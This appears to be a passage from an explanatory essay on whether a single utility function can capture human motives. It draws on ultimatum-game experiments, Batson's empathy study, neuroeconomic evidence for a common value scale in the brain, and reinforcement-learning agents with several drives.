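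One candidate comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the form Clavien and Chapuisat give, a person's utility is her own payoff, minus γ for every dollar she is behind and β for every dollar she is ahead. If γ is 1 and the total is $10, an offer of $2 leaves the responder $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4 and she rejects it. An offer of $4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts. She rejects any offer below about $3.33.

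Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders also often rejected offers of more than half the money. To reject $6 out of $10, someone with Fehr and Schmidt's function would need a β above 3, meaning that being $1 ahead would bother her more than losing $3. A better explanation is that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it later. A single function can include that obligation, but an economist would have to know the local customs to write that function.

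A stronger objection to any function of payoffs comes from an experiment by Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which Dana and colleagues cite as evidence that people judge intentions. Responders could accept or reject an offer of $2 out of $10, or the equivalent in points. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 44% rejected the offer. When the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing, 9% rejected it. In both cases, accepting gave the responder 2 and the proposer 8, and rejecting gave both nothing, so the responder's function must include what the proposer could have done instead. This addition is easy to test because an experimenter controls the proposer's options.

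### Which motives the function should include

Some experiments ask what a person's function should contain, and can't show how many functions she has. In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks. The students could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave after two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch them all. To vary how much empathy they felt, Batson told some students that Elaine shared their values and interests and told others that she didn't. The share who offered to take her place was:

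| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine was different** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine was similar** | 91% | 82% |

Someone who helps only to stop feeling upset can also get relief by leaving. When they could leave, most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them did, while those who thought she was similar helped anyway. The utility function of the students who felt similar to her should therefore include Elaine's pain as well as their own distress at seeing it. This is the distinction Butler drew between the owner of a desire and its object. *Altruism and morality* reports that Batson's later work also found no support for self-serving explanations when people felt strong empathy.

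Each group had only 11 students, and those who took Elaine's place might have wanted to avoid the guilt they would still have felt after leaving. Batson's later experiments tried to rule out such explanations. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person, so helping her is not purely selfless. None of these explanations requires a second utility function.

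Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tried to measure several motives at once by fitting a function to each player's choices in prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. The function included the player's own payoff, how she felt about being ahead or behind, and the Kantian motive of *homo moralis*, a concern for what would happen if everyone acted as she did. People varied widely, but two types described the group well. Both had the Kantian concern, which one type combined with a dislike of inequality and the other with spite.

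This is some evidence that people like *homo moralis* exist, which the evolutionary argument could not provide. It also supports extended utility, since one function with a few terms fit people's choices fairly well across several games. But although the function needs the Kantian term to fit those choices, people might arrive at them in another way. Someone who reasons as a member of a team will often cooperate when a Kantian would. Telling them apart would require games in which they would act differently, such as the dropped phone call.

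### A common scale in the brain

If the brain put food, money and promises on one scale before choosing between them, a utility function would describe part of how the brain makes choices, as well as the choices themselves. In 2011, the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher had hungry and thirsty volunteers make risky choices for money, food and water, some of them in a brain scanner. Some brain regions responded mainly to the value of one kind of reward, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked the value of both money and food, apparently on the same scale. The following year, they pooled 13 scanning studies and found that signals for different rewards overlapped in this area. They called this a common neural currency.

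Jack Vromen had already objected in 2010 to earlier claims that the utility function physically exists in the brain. *Altruism and morality* reports his argument that the neural evidence was at best consistent with the predictions of expected utility theory. In scanning studies, researchers infer from a person's choices how much she values each option, then look for brain activity that rises with that value. But attention, excitement and readiness to act may rise with it too, so the activity may reflect those instead.

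In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further, arguing that the brain may not normally represent value on a common scale. It could learn directly which action to take in which situation, by making an action more likely after it turns out well. The brain would then contain a behavioural function with no utility function inside it, even if a utility function fitted the resulting choices.

A useful test is whether an option's signal stays the same when the alternatives change. In 2008, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that many value-tracking neurons in monkeys responded to a given juice in the same way whichever other juice was on offer. This favours a common currency over a signal that only reflects the comparison being made. But juice, snacks and money are the easiest cases for the theory, because nearly everyone trades them off readily. Etzioni and Isaac disagree about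 whether Bonnie's promise to babysit goes on the same scale as her taxi fare, and the experiments provide little evidence on that.

There is also evidence that the brain receives several separate reward signals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) reviews some of it. Individual neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, respond to different features of a reward, and several pathways from the body carry separate reward signals to them. This makes it less likely that the brain puts all rewards on a single scale at the earliest stage of learning, but it could still combine the signals later, when it chooses.

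### Learners with several drives

Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, which compared artificial agents that learn by trial and error from a single overall reward with agents made up of several competing "selves". The agents with several selves did better in complex, changing environments. This is a reason for an engineer to keep drives such as hunger and thirst separate, and natural selection could favour separate drives for the same reason, but it doesn't rule out a single function. Hamidi and Deacon concede that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, even when a drive matters more in some circumstances, because those circumstances can be included in the description of the agent's situation.

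They think the real difficulty comes from drives that set limits. Suppose an animal can forage in a dangerous place, with 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, or a safe place, with 2 units and no risk. It wants as much food as possible without exceeding a 1% risk of death. Its best policy is to toss a coin between the two places, which brings 6 units on average and a 1% risk. If each outcome has a fixed reward, the coin toss can't be strictly best, because its average reward is always halfway between those of the two places. The example therefore rules out a single reward that the animal maximises on average, but not the broader claim that a utility function can represent its ranking. Such a function would apply to whole policies, placing every policy that respects the limit above every policy that breaks it, and then ranking by food.
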